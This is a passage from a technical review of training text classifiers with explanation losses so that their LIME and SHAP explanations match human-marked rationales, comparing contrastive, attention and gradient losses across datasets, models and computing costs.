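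| HateXplain | DistilBERT | 0.20 | −0.80 | +1.11 | +0.25 | −0.03 |
| HateXplain | BERT-Mini | 0.29 | −0.84 | +2.46 | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| HateXplain | TF-IDF | 0.002 | −9.35 | +6.96 | +0.13 | −0.10 |
| Film reviews | DistilBERT | 0.12 | −0.28 | +0.50 | +0.25 | −0.05 |
| Film reviews | BERT-Mini | 0.26 | +0.28 | +0.39 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Film reviews | TF-IDF | 0.09 | +0.56 | +0.85 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| Tweets | DistilBERT | 0.64 | +0.09 | +1.32 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
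| Tweets | BERT-Mini | 0.19 | +0.37 | +0.64 | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| Tweets | TF-IDF | 0.42 | +0.24 | +0.40 | +0.01 | −0.02 |

Most of the gains in plausibility are small. When a post has one marked word, moving it from second to first place in LIME's ranking raises that post's AUPRC from 50 to 100. DistilBERT's gain of 1.11 points on HateXplain equals one such correction in every 45 posts.

The TF-IDF model gained far more on HateXplain, but its *w*₁ of 0.002 weights the contrastive loss 499 times as heavily as the classification loss. Its accuracy fell by more than nine points, which few developers would accept. The trade-off was better with all three HateXplain classes, where a TF-IDF model gained 7.09 points of AUPRC and lost 3.17 points of accuracy.

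Five of the nine models improved on both accuracy and AUPRC. This is consistent with the theory, because the Pareto frontier concerns the two losses on the training data, not accuracy on new texts. A model that minimises the classification loss may have learned accidental patterns in its training texts, and a second loss can reduce that problem. A conflict between the training losses therefore does not prove that developers must give up accuracy to get more plausible explanations.

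Resck and colleagues selected these models by hand from plots of accuracy and AUPRC on the test data, using what they call "good judgment". The model with ordinary training was one of the candidates, so an improvement in AUPRC was almost certain. AUPRC rose in all 36 combinations of dataset, model, explainer and number of random sets. The size of the gains is more informative than their consistency, but selecting models on the test data probably inflates it too. Selecting a model on separate validation texts and then testing it once would give a fairer estimate.

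Some of the changes are also tiny in absolute terms. The accuracy changes on film reviews are all multiples of about 0.28 points, which corresponds to one review in a test set of 360. BERT-Mini's gain of 0.28 points would then mean a net gain of one correctly classified review.

### Explanations that were poor to begin with

About half of DistilBERT's explanations on HateXplain already had a perfect AUPRC after ordinary training, so they could not improve. The average AUPRC of the others rose by 3.3 points (5.3% in relative terms), compared with 1.1 points across all explanations. The explanations that had been perfect lost less than one point.

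This suggests that the loss helps most where explanations disagree with annotators, which is where a developer would want it to help. However, part of this pattern would appear even if the loss had no effect, because LIME's scores vary between runs. Explanations that were perfect by chance in the first run can only stay the same or get worse, while those that scored poorly by chance tend to improve. To isolate the effect of the loss, researchers could run LIME twice on the original model, using one run to form the groups and the other as the baseline for measuring change.

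Film reviews leave much more room for improvement, but the gains there are hard to interpret. The relative gain of 4.39% implies that DistilBERT's AUPRC rose from only about 11.4 to 11.9. Annotators marked about 8% of the words, so a random ranking would score close to 8. DistilBERT and BERT-Mini read at most 512 tokens of each review, so no explainer can find a rationale that occurs after that point. LIME's scores are also likely to be noisy with 1,000 altered copies per review.

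### SHAP, BERT-Large and posts from another dataset

Since the loss does not involve an explainer, its effect should appear in explanations from more than one explainer. SHAP's explanations also improved, sometimes much more than LIME's. For DistilBERT on tweets, where Resck and colleagues selected a model with the same weights for both explainers, AUPRC rose by 1.32 points for LIME and 4.79 points for SHAP.

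BERT-Large, which has several times as many weights as DistilBERT, showed the same pattern on HateXplain. AUPRC rose by 2.51 points for LIME and 8.79 for SHAP, while accuracy fell by 0.73 points. The relative gains imply that AUPRC went from about 69.5 to 72.0 for LIME and from about 61.5 to 70.3 for SHAP. SHAP's explanations had matched the human annotations much less closely than LIME's before training, but matched them about as well afterward. On tweets, AUPRC rose by 0.94 points for LIME and 1.71 for SHAP, with almost no change in accuracy.

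These results support the claim that the loss is explainer-agnostic, at least for two explainers that work by removing words. They do not cover gradients or attention. In a separate comparison on BERT, the contrastive loss gave slightly more plausible LIME explanations but slightly lower accuracy than the HateXplain attention loss.

Resck and colleagues also tested DistilBERT on HatEval, a collection of tweets focused on hate speech against particular groups. The classifier had trained only on HateXplain, so these tweets were out-of-domain. The selected model did 0.47 points better on HatEval than the ordinary one, even though it lost 0.80 points on HateXplain. Another model on the frontier gained 1.32 points on HatEval but lost 3.64 on HateXplain.

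One explanation is that marked words, such as slurs, indicate hate speech in both datasets, while other patterns in HateXplain do not carry over. But the evidence comes from one network and one additional dataset, and a gain of half a point could easily be due to chance.

### Why sufficiency rises

Sufficiency improved more than any other measure of the explanations, especially on HateXplain. Part of this gain comes from how the loss works. The sufficiency test gives the classifier only the highlighted words, which are unfamiliar input for a classifier trained only on complete texts. The contrastive loss trains the classifier on such fragments and raises the score of the correct class for the rationale. If LIME then highlights words from the rationale, the classifier will probably be more confident about those words alone.

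For example, suppose a classifier gives a complete review a 0.95 probability of being positive and gives "great loved" 0.60. Under Resck and colleagues' sign convention, sufficiency is 0.60 − 0.95 = −0.35. If training raises the second probability to 0.85 and leaves the first unchanged, sufficiency improves to −0.10. The classifier has become better at judging fragments, but it may still use "great" and "loved" in the complete review as it did before.

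For DistilBERT on HateXplain, sufficiency rises well above zero as the contrastive loss is given more weight. The classifier then assigns a higher probability of hate speech to the highlighted words alone than to the whole post. The highlighted words are therefore strong evidence for the classifier, but it may still be using the other words to lower the probability.

Comprehensiveness tests the opposite case, a text without its highlighted words. The contrastive loss uses such texts only when a short random set of words happens to miss the rationale. Comprehensiveness fell slightly in most cases. Resck and colleagues describe these drops as an order of magnitude smaller than the gains in sufficiency. That is true of DistilBERT and BERT-Mini on HateXplain, but the TF-IDF model lost 0.10 in comprehensiveness and gained 0.13 in sufficiency.

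The contrast examples of Zaidan and colleagues would address comprehensiveness more directly, since the score must fall when a marked phrase is removed. A developer could use both kinds of altered text, training the model to give a high score to the rationale alone and a lower score to the text without it.

### The missing user study

Resck and colleagues did not ask people to judge the new explanations. They argue that this would repeat the original annotation, because participants would again compare highlighted words with their own idea of a good rationale. This argument is reasonable if the only question is whether an explanation matches human judgement, but a user study can also measure whether explanations change what people believe about a classifier.

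Teso and Kersting showed 17 students three sessions in which a program learned to classify small black-and-white images, with the same images and predictions each time. Without explanations, 35% of the students believed that the program had learned the correct rule. The share was 65% when explanations eventually highlighted the relevant pixels and 12% when they did not.

The study is small and its task is artificial, but agreement with human expectations clearly affected trust even though the predictions were the same. The study does not show whether readers would notice a gain of one or two points of AUPRC. Resck and colleagues leave a large study of user trust to future work.

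## Models, training access and computing cost

Every classifier produces class scores, which are all the contrastive loss needs, but many lack the attention weights that some other losses use. The table shows which losses work with which classifiers. Resck and colleagues tested the contrastive loss only on logistic regression and BERT-type encoders, so its entries for other models are inferred from the formula.

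| Classifier | Attention loss | Input-gradient loss | LIME loss | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Random forest | No | No | Only to choose between finished forests | Only to choose between finished forests |
| Gradient-boosted trees | No | No | With a custom training objective | With a custom training objective |
| Recurrent network | Only if it has an attention layer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
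| BERT-type encoder | Yes, if the software returns the weights | Yes, if the software allows second derivatives | Yes | Yes |
| Decoder language model | As for encoders, but much of the attention may go to the first token | As for encoders | Yes | Yes |
| State-space or linear-attention model | Only on reconstructed weights | If the software allows second derivatives | Yes | Yes |
| Any model behind a service that accepts only labelled examples | No | No | No | No |

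A random forest has no weights to adjust by gradient descent, whereas gradient boosting adds trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the gradients of the loss with respect to the current outputs. A developer can therefore train a gradient-boosted model on the contrastive loss by adding the rationale and the random word sets to the training data as extra rows and supplying the loss's gradients. The next tree then learns to raise the rationale's score and lower the others. The same method works for a LIME loss, because LIME's scores are weighted sums of the model's outputs. Input gradients are useless for both kinds of ensemble.

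### Fused attention kernels

A kernel is a program that runs on a graphics processor. The standard calculation of attention builds the full table of weights, then uses it to mix the token vectors. A fused kernel combines these steps and works through the table in small blocks without storing all of it, which saves memory and time.

The fused attention function in the neural network library PyTorch, *torch.nn.functional.scaled_dot_product_attention*, returns only the mixed vectors, so an attention loss has no weights to compare with the rationale. PyTorch also has a larger attention module that can return the weights, but its documentation advises developers to turn this option off for the best performance. The fused function is the default in the Transformers library, according to Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, but developers can select a basic version, called "eager", that builds the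 table of attention weights.

The basic version needs more memory for longer texts. According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, the library returns the attention tables of every head in every layer. For BERT-base, that is about 83,000 weights for a post of 24 tokens and 38 million for a text of 512 tokens, or 151 MB at four bytes each. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads that reads 8,192 tokens would produce 69 billion weights for a single text, or 137 GB at two bytes each.

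Few attention losses need all of these. Supervised Rational Attention, for example, uses the CLS row of a single head. If *q* is the query vector of the CLS token in that head, *k*ⱼ the key vector of token *j* and *d* their length, the row is

$$a_j=\frac{e^{q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_i e^{q\cdot k_i/\sqrt d}}$$

A developer can calculate these 512 numbers separately and use the fused kernel for the rest. The Transformers library accepts custom attention functions, which can return attention weights. Attention losses are therefore harder to program with fused kernels, but still possible.

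Fused attention kernels also cause problems for losses on input gradients, because training with these losses requires differentiating the attention layer's backward pass. In a PyTorch forum thread, *2nd derivative for attn is not working*, a developer whose loss contained the model's derivative reported that training worked in version 1.13 but failed in version 2.1. According to the error message, the fused kernel's backward pass had no derivative. Another user suggested writing the attention layer with plain operations.

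That solution needs a lot of memory for long texts. Givans, Crawshaw and Liu (2026), in *FlashBoB*, tested it on one attention layer with 12 heads and a batch of four texts, and an 80 GB graphics processor ran out of memory at 8,192 tokens. One attention table for this batch has 3.2 billion entries, or 12.9 GB at four bytes each, and the second derivative needs several such tables. Their kernel avoids storing the tables and handled 262,144 tokens on the same processor. In complete models, it was 1.6 to 3.8 times as fast as the best exact alternative. They designed it for other methods, such as meta-learning, but a loss on input gradients requires the same calculation.

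The contrastive, occlusion and LIME losses use only ordinary forward and backward passes, so they work with the usual fused kernels.

### The first token in decoder models

Most large language models are decoders, in which each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. The first token therefore receives no information from the rest of the text, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains, so it cannot summarise the text as BERT's CLS token does. Classifiers built on decoders use the last token instead, according to library documentation quoted in the forum thread *When training Llama for sequence classification*. An attention loss can use the last token's row of the attention matrix.

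Much of that row often goes to the first token, a pattern that researchers call an attention sink. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first token received an average of 46.7% of attention across the layers of one model, and 83% in one layer. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports almost 80% for a typical prompt in Llama 3.1 405B. The first token is usually a marker for the beginning of the text, with no meaning of its own.

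Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks are useful. A head's attention weights must add up to one even when no token is relevant to it. In one Gemma 7B head they examined, the first token's value vector, which attention mixes into the result, was very small, so attending to that token changed almost nothing. The head attended sharply to the preceding token if it was an apostrophe, and otherwise to the first token. When the researchers removed the beginning marker from Gemma's input, replacing "greatest" with "best" changed other tokens' vectors much more than it did with the marker in place.

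An attention head can stay mostly idle by putting most of its attention on the first token, and a loss that treats this token like any other unmarked word works against that mechanism. Suppose a head puts 0.80 of its attention on the first token, 0.12 on "great" and 0.02 on each of four other words. If "great" is the whole rationale and the target puts all attention on it, the cross-entropy is −ln 0.12 = 2.12. Training can lower this loss by moving attention from the first token to "great", which activates a head that was mostly idle.

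A developer could instead leave out the first token and rescale the other weights to add up to one. "Great" then gets 0.12/0.20 = 0.60, and the loss is 0.51. This preserves the sink, but a head can match the rationale perfectly while 80% or even 99% of its attention goes to a token that contributes nothing. The explanation would look good even though the head hardly affected the classification.

Newer designs can remove the attention sink. Qiu and colleagues added a gate that multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, so a head can become inactive without a sink. This cut the first token's average share of attention to 4.8% and also improved the model. But the gate acts after the attention weights are applied, so those weights no longer measure how much a head contributes. If a gate multiplies a head's whole output by 0.05, a word with an attention weight of 0.9 has an effective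 weight of only 0.045. An attention loss would have to include the gate to account for this.

A developer can also remove a decoder's restriction to earlier tokens, using a setting in the Transformers library that lets every token attend to every other. Because the model was pretrained with the restriction, it may need further training to work well without it.

### Models without standard attention

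State-space models such as Mamba process a text in order and carry information forward in a state of fixed size. In a simplified version with one number per token, the state *h* and output *y* are

$$h_t=a_t h_{t-1}+b_t x_t,\qquad y_t=c_t h_t$$

The model calculates *a*, *b* and *c* from the text. It has no table of attention weights, but substituting each state into the next gives a similar sum. For the third token it is

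$$y_3=c_3a_3a_2b_1\,x_1+c_3a_3b_2\,x_2+c_3b_3\,x_3$$

The factor in front of each *x* is its weight in the output. If both *a* values are 0.5, *c*₃ is 1, and the *b* values are 1, −1 and 1, the weights are 0.25, −0.5 and 1. These weights can be negative and need not add up to one, so the targets for ordinary attention need some conversion to fit them.

*First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) uses weights of this kind, known as hidden attention, to study the model Falcon-Mamba-7B. The first token again receives the largest share, and its share grows with depth. The paper checks for a sink separately in each channel, or each number in a token's vector. Since each channel has its own weights, an attention loss would have many more sets of weights to choose from than in BERT, which has twelve heads per layer.

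Linear attention raises a similar difficulty because it doesn't need the table either. It replaces the exponential in the attention formula with a product that lets the model keep a running sum over earlier tokens. Hybrid models combine such layers with standard attention layers. A developer could supervise the standard layers, but information about the marked words can also reach the classification layer through the others. An output-based loss needs no changes for any of these designs.

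### Training through a service

Some models can be trained only through a service. If the service accepts a file of labelled texts and trains the model with its own loss, the customer cannot add an explanation loss, even one that needs only the model's outputs.

The customer can still use rationales as training data. Resck and colleagues start from a simple version of their method that replaces each text with its rationale and keeps the label. Adding these rationales to the full texts as separate examples, such as "great loved" with the label positive, requires only an ordinary training file. Teso and Kersting's counterexamples, which change an irrelevant word and keep the label, also require only an ordinary training file.

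The customer can't turn the contrastive loss into labelled examples in this way, because the loss compares the scores of different texts and a label describes only one. Suppose the rationale and two random sets of words each score 2 for positive and −2 for negative. The classifier gives the rationale a 0.982 probability of being positive, so the cross-entropy is only 0.018 and training on the rationale with a positive label hardly changes the classifier. The contrastive loss is 1.099, and its slope with respect to the rationale's score is −0.667, because the rationale scores no higher than the random words.

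Random words from a positive review are not evidence of a bad film, so labelling them negative would be wrong. A customer could instead add each random set to the training data twice, once with each label. If *p* is the predicted probability of the positive label, the total cross-entropy for the two copies is −ln *p* − ln(1 − *p*). This is lowest at *p* = 0.5, so training would push predictions for random words towards 0.5. The method imitates part of the contrastive loss, but uses a fixed target instead of a comparison with the rationale. It would also push predictions towards 0.5 for marked words that happen to be in the random sets.

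If the service returns probabilities, the customer can have it train several versions of the model, each with different added data, run LIME on each version and, of those with acceptable accuracy, keep the one whose explanations best match the rationales.

### Passes per training text

When developers control the training, the amount of computation depends mainly on the number of passes through the network. A forward pass calculates the outputs, and a backward pass calculates the gradients for training. The backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass, so ordinary training takes about as much computation per text as three forward passes.

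An attention loss adds no passes, because the forward pass already produces the attention weights. A loss on input × gradient needs a forward pass, a calculation of the input gradient that takes about as much computation, and a backward pass through both. Together, these take about as much computation as six forward passes. Integrated gradients repeats these steps at every point along its path, and a LIME loss requires training on every altered copy of a text. Qureshi and colleagues used 15 points and 128 copies. The table gives approximate totals for one run through 10,000 training texts.

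| Training | Forward passes | Total cost, in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Attention loss | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Input × gradient loss | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| Contrastive loss, two random sets | 40,000 | 120,000 |
| Integrated gradients loss, 15 points | 160,000 | 930,000 |
| LIME loss, 128 copies | 1,290,000 | 3,870,000 |
| Contrastive loss, frozen encoder | 40,000, once only | 40,000, once only |

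Training with the LIME loss takes about 129 times as much computation as ordinary training. Qureshi and colleagues reduced the computation by explaining only texts labelled "detrimental", which make up 59% of their version of HateXplain. For 10,000 texts with the same proportion of detrimental texts, this approach would require about 770,000 forward passes.

The table overstates the computation the contrastive loss requires, because its extra texts are short. In Resck and colleagues' version of HateXplain, a post averages 23.9 words and a rationale 3.4, so one rationale and two random sets add about 10 words, or 43%. For tweets, they add 81%. The short texts reduce computation only if the software processes them in separate batches instead of padding them to the length of full posts.

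With a frozen encoder, the developer can store the vectors from the first pass and reuse them to train the final layer. For BERT-base, 40,000 vectors of 768 numbers take up about 123 MB. Running the final layer on all of them takes fewer multiplications than running BERT on a single 24-token post. This makes it practical to train the 30 models that Resck and colleagues wanted for their frontier. Training the whole network for five epochs per model would take six million forward passes and as many backward passes.

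However, the stored random sets stay the same throughout training, and drawing new ones requires new passes. A LIME loss could store vectors in the same way, which would take about 4 GB for 10,000 texts with 129 vectors each.

Evaluation can take more computation than training. Explaining 1,000 test texts with LIME, at 1,000 altered copies each, takes a million forward passes. Resck and colleagues took on the order of a month to run their experiments, and they say the thousands of passes that explainers require for each text significantly limit testing on larger models.

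### The price of a frozen encoder

Freezing the encoder reduces the computation needed for training and makes the training problem convex, but it also fixes the features that the final layer can use. Suppose "great" raises one of these features by 1.0 and an exclamation mark raises the same feature by 0.5, and neither affects any other feature. Whatever weight the final layer gives this feature, "great" will have twice the effect of the exclamation mark. If the exclamation mark affected a different feature instead, the layer could set that feature's weight to zero. A vector of 768 numbers has enough dimensions to separate many pairs of words, but a word's effect on the vector changes with its context, and the same weights have to suit all the training texts.

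An attention loss has no effect on a frozen encoder, because training the final layer does not change the attention weights. The contrastive loss can still change which features affect the prediction. Resck and colleagues' TF-IDF model also has fixed features. They compressed each word-count vector to 200 numbers before training, so the model could not give every word in the vocabulary an independent weight.

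A frozen encoder may also lack features that the task needs. BERT's vocabulary is missing many of the slurs in HateXplain, so Resck and colleagues added the words that occurred more than ten times to their smaller models' vocabularies and trained those encoders to predict masked words in the posts. They acknowledge that a larger encoder helps less when only the final layer learns from the labels and rationales.

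In their comparison with the HateXplain attention loss, they first trained all of BERT on the labels, then froze it and applied the contrastive loss to the final layer. This kept accuracy comparable, but the first stage didn't use rationales. If the training texts contain a misleading cue, the encoder can build it into its features before the contrastive loss is applied. Training the whole network with both losses from the start could prevent that, but it would require the extra passes and lose the guarantee of a convex problem.

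## Direct comparisons of the methods

A developer training a BERT-type classifier can use any of the explanation losses, so resource needs and model access alone don't determine which one to choose. Results from separate papers are hard to compare because the papers use different networks, texts and measures. Few studies train the same network with different explanation losses. Resck and colleagues compared the contrastive loss with an attention loss, Qureshi and colleagues compared losses on four explainers, and Joshi and colleagues tested three explainers with six comparison functions each.

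### The contrastive loss and the HateXplain attention loss

Resck and colleagues used BERT-base with all three HateXplain classes and judged the explanations with LIME. They trained models with the attention loss at values of λ from 0.001 to 100. For the contrastive loss, they used two random word sets per post and chose the weights with NISE. They then plotted accuracy against AUPRC on the test data and picked one model for each method.

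| Loss | Accuracy (%) | AUPRC (%) | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 67.47 | 72.00 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Contrastive | 66.54 | 73.02 | 0.14 | 0.40 |

Higher is better in every column, including sufficiency. The contrastive loss made the explanations about one point more plausible and the classifier about one point less accurate.

This pattern would appear even if the two losses were equally good. Each method produces a curve of models, ranging from more accurate to more plausible. If the curves were identical, picking a model slightly further towards plausibility for the contrastive loss would give it a higher AUPRC and a lower accuracy. A fairer comparison would choose two models with the same accuracy on validation posts, then compare their AUPRC on test posts.

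The largest difference is in comprehensiveness, where the attention loss leads by 0.13. Resck and colleagues conclude that their method improves plausibility while preserving faithfulness, but its advantage in sufficiency is only 0.02. The gap in comprehensiveness could partly reflect a difference in the classifiers' confidence. Suppose the two classifiers give complete posts average probabilities of 0.85 and 0.72, and both fall to 0.32 without the highlighted words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.53 and 0.40, although the remaining words support both predictions equally. The penalty on large weights in the final layer could make the contrastive model less confident. Average probabilities for the complete posts would help test this explanation.

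Training with the attention loss also updated every layer of BERT, while training with the contrastive loss updated only the final layer. The results therefore reflect both the choice of loss and the number of layers trained. An attention loss cannot work with a frozen encoder, so a matched comparison would have to train the whole network with each loss.

The two losses also used different sets of posts. In Mathew and colleagues' original method, the target for a normal post is equal attention on every word. The contrastive loss has no term for normal posts, which make up 41% of those with a majority label, because these posts have no rationales. Resck and colleagues did remove one difference between the methods by giving both losses binary rationales instead of averages over annotators.

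Chance may account for some of the differences. Resck and colleagues note that the curve for the attention loss is less stable because its training involves randomness. But the encoder that the contrastive model starts from was also trained with randomness. They report one result per method and no spread over repeated runs, so it is unclear whether a gap of one point would remain with a different random seed.

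Resck and colleagues' table has no row for BERT with ordinary training. In the experiments of Mathew and colleagues, LIME's explanations of ordinary BERT had an AUPRC of 0.747, which is higher than either result in the table. The comparison is rough because the two studies treated the rationales differently. Resck and colleagues looked for a model with better AUPRC when they chose from the contrastive curve, so their model probably improved on its starting point.

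They left losses on gradients to future work. They argue that the HateXplain loss is a suitable stand-in for other methods that learn to extract rationales during the forward pass, such as UNIREX. Even if that is right, the experiment covers one dataset and one explainer, and it does not show how the contrastive loss compares with input × gradient.

### Four explainers as losses

Qureshi and colleagues trained classifiers with losses on LIME, integrated gradients, input × gradient and attention. Each loss is the KL divergence from the human rationale to the explainer's scores, with both scaled to sum to one. For English, they trained RoBERTa-base on HateXplain, merging the hateful and offensive classes into one "detrimental" class. For Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, they trained the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa-base on BullySent, a collection of 6,436 social media posts with marked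 words.

They measured plausibility by token F1 and faithfulness by how much the prediction fell after removing the highlighted words, which is the same idea as comprehensiveness. They highlighted either a fixed number of top-scoring words or all words with scores above a threshold. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is for top-scoring words and the second is for the threshold.

| Loss on | English: F1 | English: token F1 | English: fall | Hinglish: F1 | Hinglish: token F1 | Hinglish: fall |
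|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | not reported | not reported | 0.83 | not reported | not reported |
| LIME | 0.84 | 0.19 / 0.22 | 0.25 / 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.45 / 0.34 | 0.41 / 0.45 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.83 | 0.39 / 0.44 | 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.23 / 0.22 | 0.41 / 0.82 |
| Input × gradient | 0.82 | 0.38 / 0.35 | 0.63 / 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.16 / 0.12 | 0.68 / 0.54 |
| Attention | 0.84 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.64 / 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.21 / 0.17 | 0.30 / 0.30 |

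Classification improved by at most 0.02, and the paper reports neither random seeds nor the spread of results. The differences in plausibility were much larger. Attention agreed best with annotators on English posts, with a token F1 of up to 0.60, while LIME did best on Hinglish, with 0.45. Qureshi and colleagues suggest that removing words captures Hinglish cues better than attention or gradients. However, their appendix describes attention as the best match on both datasets and LIME as the worst by overlap with the rationale, which contradicts the Hinglish results in their table.

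The table cannot show how much any loss improved the explanations, because it has no plausibility scores for the model trained without an explanation loss. Each of the other models also seems to be judged only by the explainer that guided its training. Attention could score highest on English posts partly because it would have scored higher even without an explanation loss, as it did on Mathew and colleagues' ordinary BERT. Separating the effect of the loss from that of the explainer would require applying all four explainers to all five models, which is 20 combinations per language. The paper appears to cover four of these.

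LIME's English scores are surprisingly low. The model trained on LIME's explanations had a token F1 of 0.19 to 0.22, so its explanations agreed with annotators about as well as random words would. An average HateXplain post has 23.4 tokens, 5.5 of them marked. Choosing five tokens at random would give an expected precision of 0.235 and a recall of 0.214, for a token F1 of roughly 0.22, and highlighting the entire post would give about 0.38. On Mathew and colleagues' ordinary BERT, by contrast, LIME's AUPRC was about three times what random scores would give.

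One possible reason is noise from the small number of altered copies. Another is that the loss may not have trained the classifier, because the standard LIME package passes no gradients back to the network. If the code uses the package unchanged, the classifier in the LIME row is an ordinary classifier that went through a longer training procedure. Its gain of 0.02 in English F1 would then be due to chance, and no other loss in the study produced a larger gain.

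The study also used Kendall's τ to measure how closely the explainers agree on the ranking of words. Kendall's τ is the share of word pairs that two explainers put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The highest value was about 0.45, for attention and input × gradient, so they agreed on a little under three-quarters of the pairs. LIME's correlations with the others were near zero or negative. Qureshi and colleagues attribute this to LIME scoring whole words while the others score pieces of words, but noisy LIME scores would produce the same result.

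The faithfulness scores depend heavily on how many words are removed. If all the words in a 23-word post had equal scores, each would score 0.043. A threshold of 0.01, one of those in the study, would remove all of them, while a threshold of 0.05 would remove none. With integrated gradients on Hinglish, the prediction fell by 0.41 when the top words were removed and by 0.82 when words above the threshold were removed. Qureshi and colleagues call integrated gradients the most faithful method on both datasets, but input × gradient did better on Hinglish when the top words were removed, with a fall of 0.68.

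The tuning may also have favoured some losses. Qureshi and colleagues report one best weight λ for each dataset, 5 for English and 0.05 for Hinglish, rather than one for each loss. A weight that suits the attention loss may not suit the LIME loss, even though both use the KL divergence.

### Explainers and comparison functions

The widest and oldest comparison is ER-Test, which Joshi and colleagues built in 2022 to test whether explanation losses help on out-of-domain texts. They trained BigBird-Base, a transformer encoder for texts of up to 4,096 tokens, with losses on input × gradient, last-layer attention and a UNIREX extractor. They paired each of the three with six comparison functions and ran every pairing with three random seeds.

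For sentiment, the models trained on SST-2 and were tested on Amazon product reviews, Yelp business reviews and the long reviews in the Movie Reviews dataset. For natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, they trained on e-SNLI and were tested on MNLI, which was not used in training. The table gives the lowest and highest averages over the six comparison functions, as accuracy for sentiment and macro F1 for inference.

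| Test data | Ordinary training | Input × gradient | Attention | UNIREX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (in-domain) | 94.2 | 94.1–94.6 | 93.9–94.9 | 93.8–94.7 |
| Amazon | 90.7 | 89.5–92.0 | 91.4–92.2 | 85.1–90.2 |
| Yelp | 92.1 | 88.0–94.6 | 93.9–94.8 | 82.3–93.4 |
| Movie Reviews | 89.8 | 84.5–95.5 | 94.8–96.7 | 74.7–94.5 |
| e-SNLI (in-domain) | 76.2 | 73.7–79.1 | 76.0–77.4 | 69.1–74.7 |
| MNLI | 46.2 | 46.6–55.3 | 48.6–51.3 | 40.9–47.0 |

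On new kinds of review, all six attention losses averaged higher than ordinary training, so the choice of comparison function carried little risk. Input × gradient was much more sensitive to that choice, reaching 95.5% on Movie Reviews with mean absolute error but only 84.5% with order loss. On natural language inference, input × gradient did best with order loss, and it did better than attention. UNIREX was usually worse than ordinary training. Joshi and colleagues suggest this may be because they left out its faithfulness loss to save computation.

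The ranking of explainers also changes with the type of test. One test used film reviews that people had edited to change their meaning, and the model had to classify both the original and the edited versions correctly. Ordinary training succeeded for 73.9% of the reviews, the attention losses for 78.5 to 81.8%, and input × gradient for 69.7 to 81.5%. Another test used artificial sentences to probe skills such as handling negation and typing errors. There, input × gradient failed less often than ordinary training on both tasks, while attention gave mixed results.

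Joshi and colleagues have weaker evidence than they suggest for their conclusion that explanation losses hardly affect in-domain performance but can bring large gains out-of-domain. With mean absolute error on input × gradient, which they give as an example of a significant gain, accuracy on Yelp rose from 92.07 to 94.55, but the ordinary model's standard deviation was 2.66 over only three seeds. Applying Welch's t-test, which they used, to the published means and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.12 for Yelp and between about 0.08 and 0.15 for the same loss on the other three out-of-domain datasets, all above their threshold of 0.05. The in-domain gain on e-SNLI, from 76.18 to 78.77, is significant at that threshold, with a p-value of about 0.03, although the paper reports no significant in-domain gains.

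Two of the six comparison functions, mean squared error and Huber loss, differ only by a factor of two in Joshi and colleagues' experiments. Huber loss equals half the squared error when errors are small and grows more slowly when they are large. Joshi and colleagues set the switch at an error of 1, but they scale all scores to lie between 0 and 1, so no error exceeds 1. Using Huber loss is therefore the same as using mean squared error with half the λ. Yet with UNIREX, accuracy on Movie Reviews was 82.5% for mean squared error and 88.7% for Huber loss. Halving λ or random variation between runs can evidently shift results by six points, which is as large as many of the differences between functions.

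The formulas for binary cross-entropy and KL divergence raise a similar problem. As printed, both reduce to the same sum for a rationale of ones and zeros:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,r_i=1}\ln \hat r_i$$

Here *r̂* is the explainer's scaled score. Results for the two functions nonetheless differ by up to 16 points. On Movie Reviews, UNIREX's accuracy is 74.7% with one function and 91.0% with the other. The code most likely uses the full binary cross-entropy, which also penalises high scores on unmarked words.

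ER-Test's attention loss differs from the HateXplain loss because of its scaling. Joshi and colleagues multiply each explainer's scores by 100 and apply a sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. An attention weight of 0.05 becomes 0.993, almost the target of 1, so raising a marked word's weight further barely reduces the loss. An attention weight of zero becomes 0.5, so an unmarked word can never reach its target of 0. Training therefore pushes attention away from unmarked words but does not require an even distribution over the marked ones. Good results with this version do not show that the HateXplain loss would do equally well.

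### Word lists and partial annotation

Rationales for individual texts were not always necessary. Joshi and colleagues also marked words automatically, using lists of positive and negative terms. With mean absolute error on input × gradient, accuracy on Movie Reviews was 95.8% with the word lists and 95.5% with human rationales. With attention, it was 94.3% with the word lists and 96.2% with human rationales. The word lists did worse on the artificial sentences, where only one of the losses tested failed less often than ordinary training.

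More rationales did not reliably give better results. Accuracy on Movie Reviews was 89.8% with no rationales, 92.4% when annotators had marked rationales for a random 5% of the training sentences, 86.2% with 15%, 89.8% with 50%, and 95.5% with rationales for every sentence. It's hard to see why going from 5% to 15% would do harm, so this pattern is probably due largely to chance.

For hate speech, Joshi and colleagues used a list of group identifiers that the classifier should ignore, as Kennedy and colleagues had done, and used only input × gradient as the explainer. On posts from the same forum as the training data, the gap between each group's false positive rate and the overall rate, summed over the groups, rose from 1.11 to between 1.39 and 2.18 with four of the comparison functions and fell to 0.56 with order loss. Training with the same word list and explainer could therefore make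 the classifier more or less fair, depending on the comparison function.

### Annotation time

ER-Test also examines whether annotators should spend their time on rationales or on more labels. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 178 workers annotated 200 sentences from SST-2. A label took 141 seconds on average, a rationale for a sentence with a known label took 110 seconds, and both together took 263 seconds. Adding a rationale nearly doubled the time per text, similar to what Zaidan and colleagues measured.

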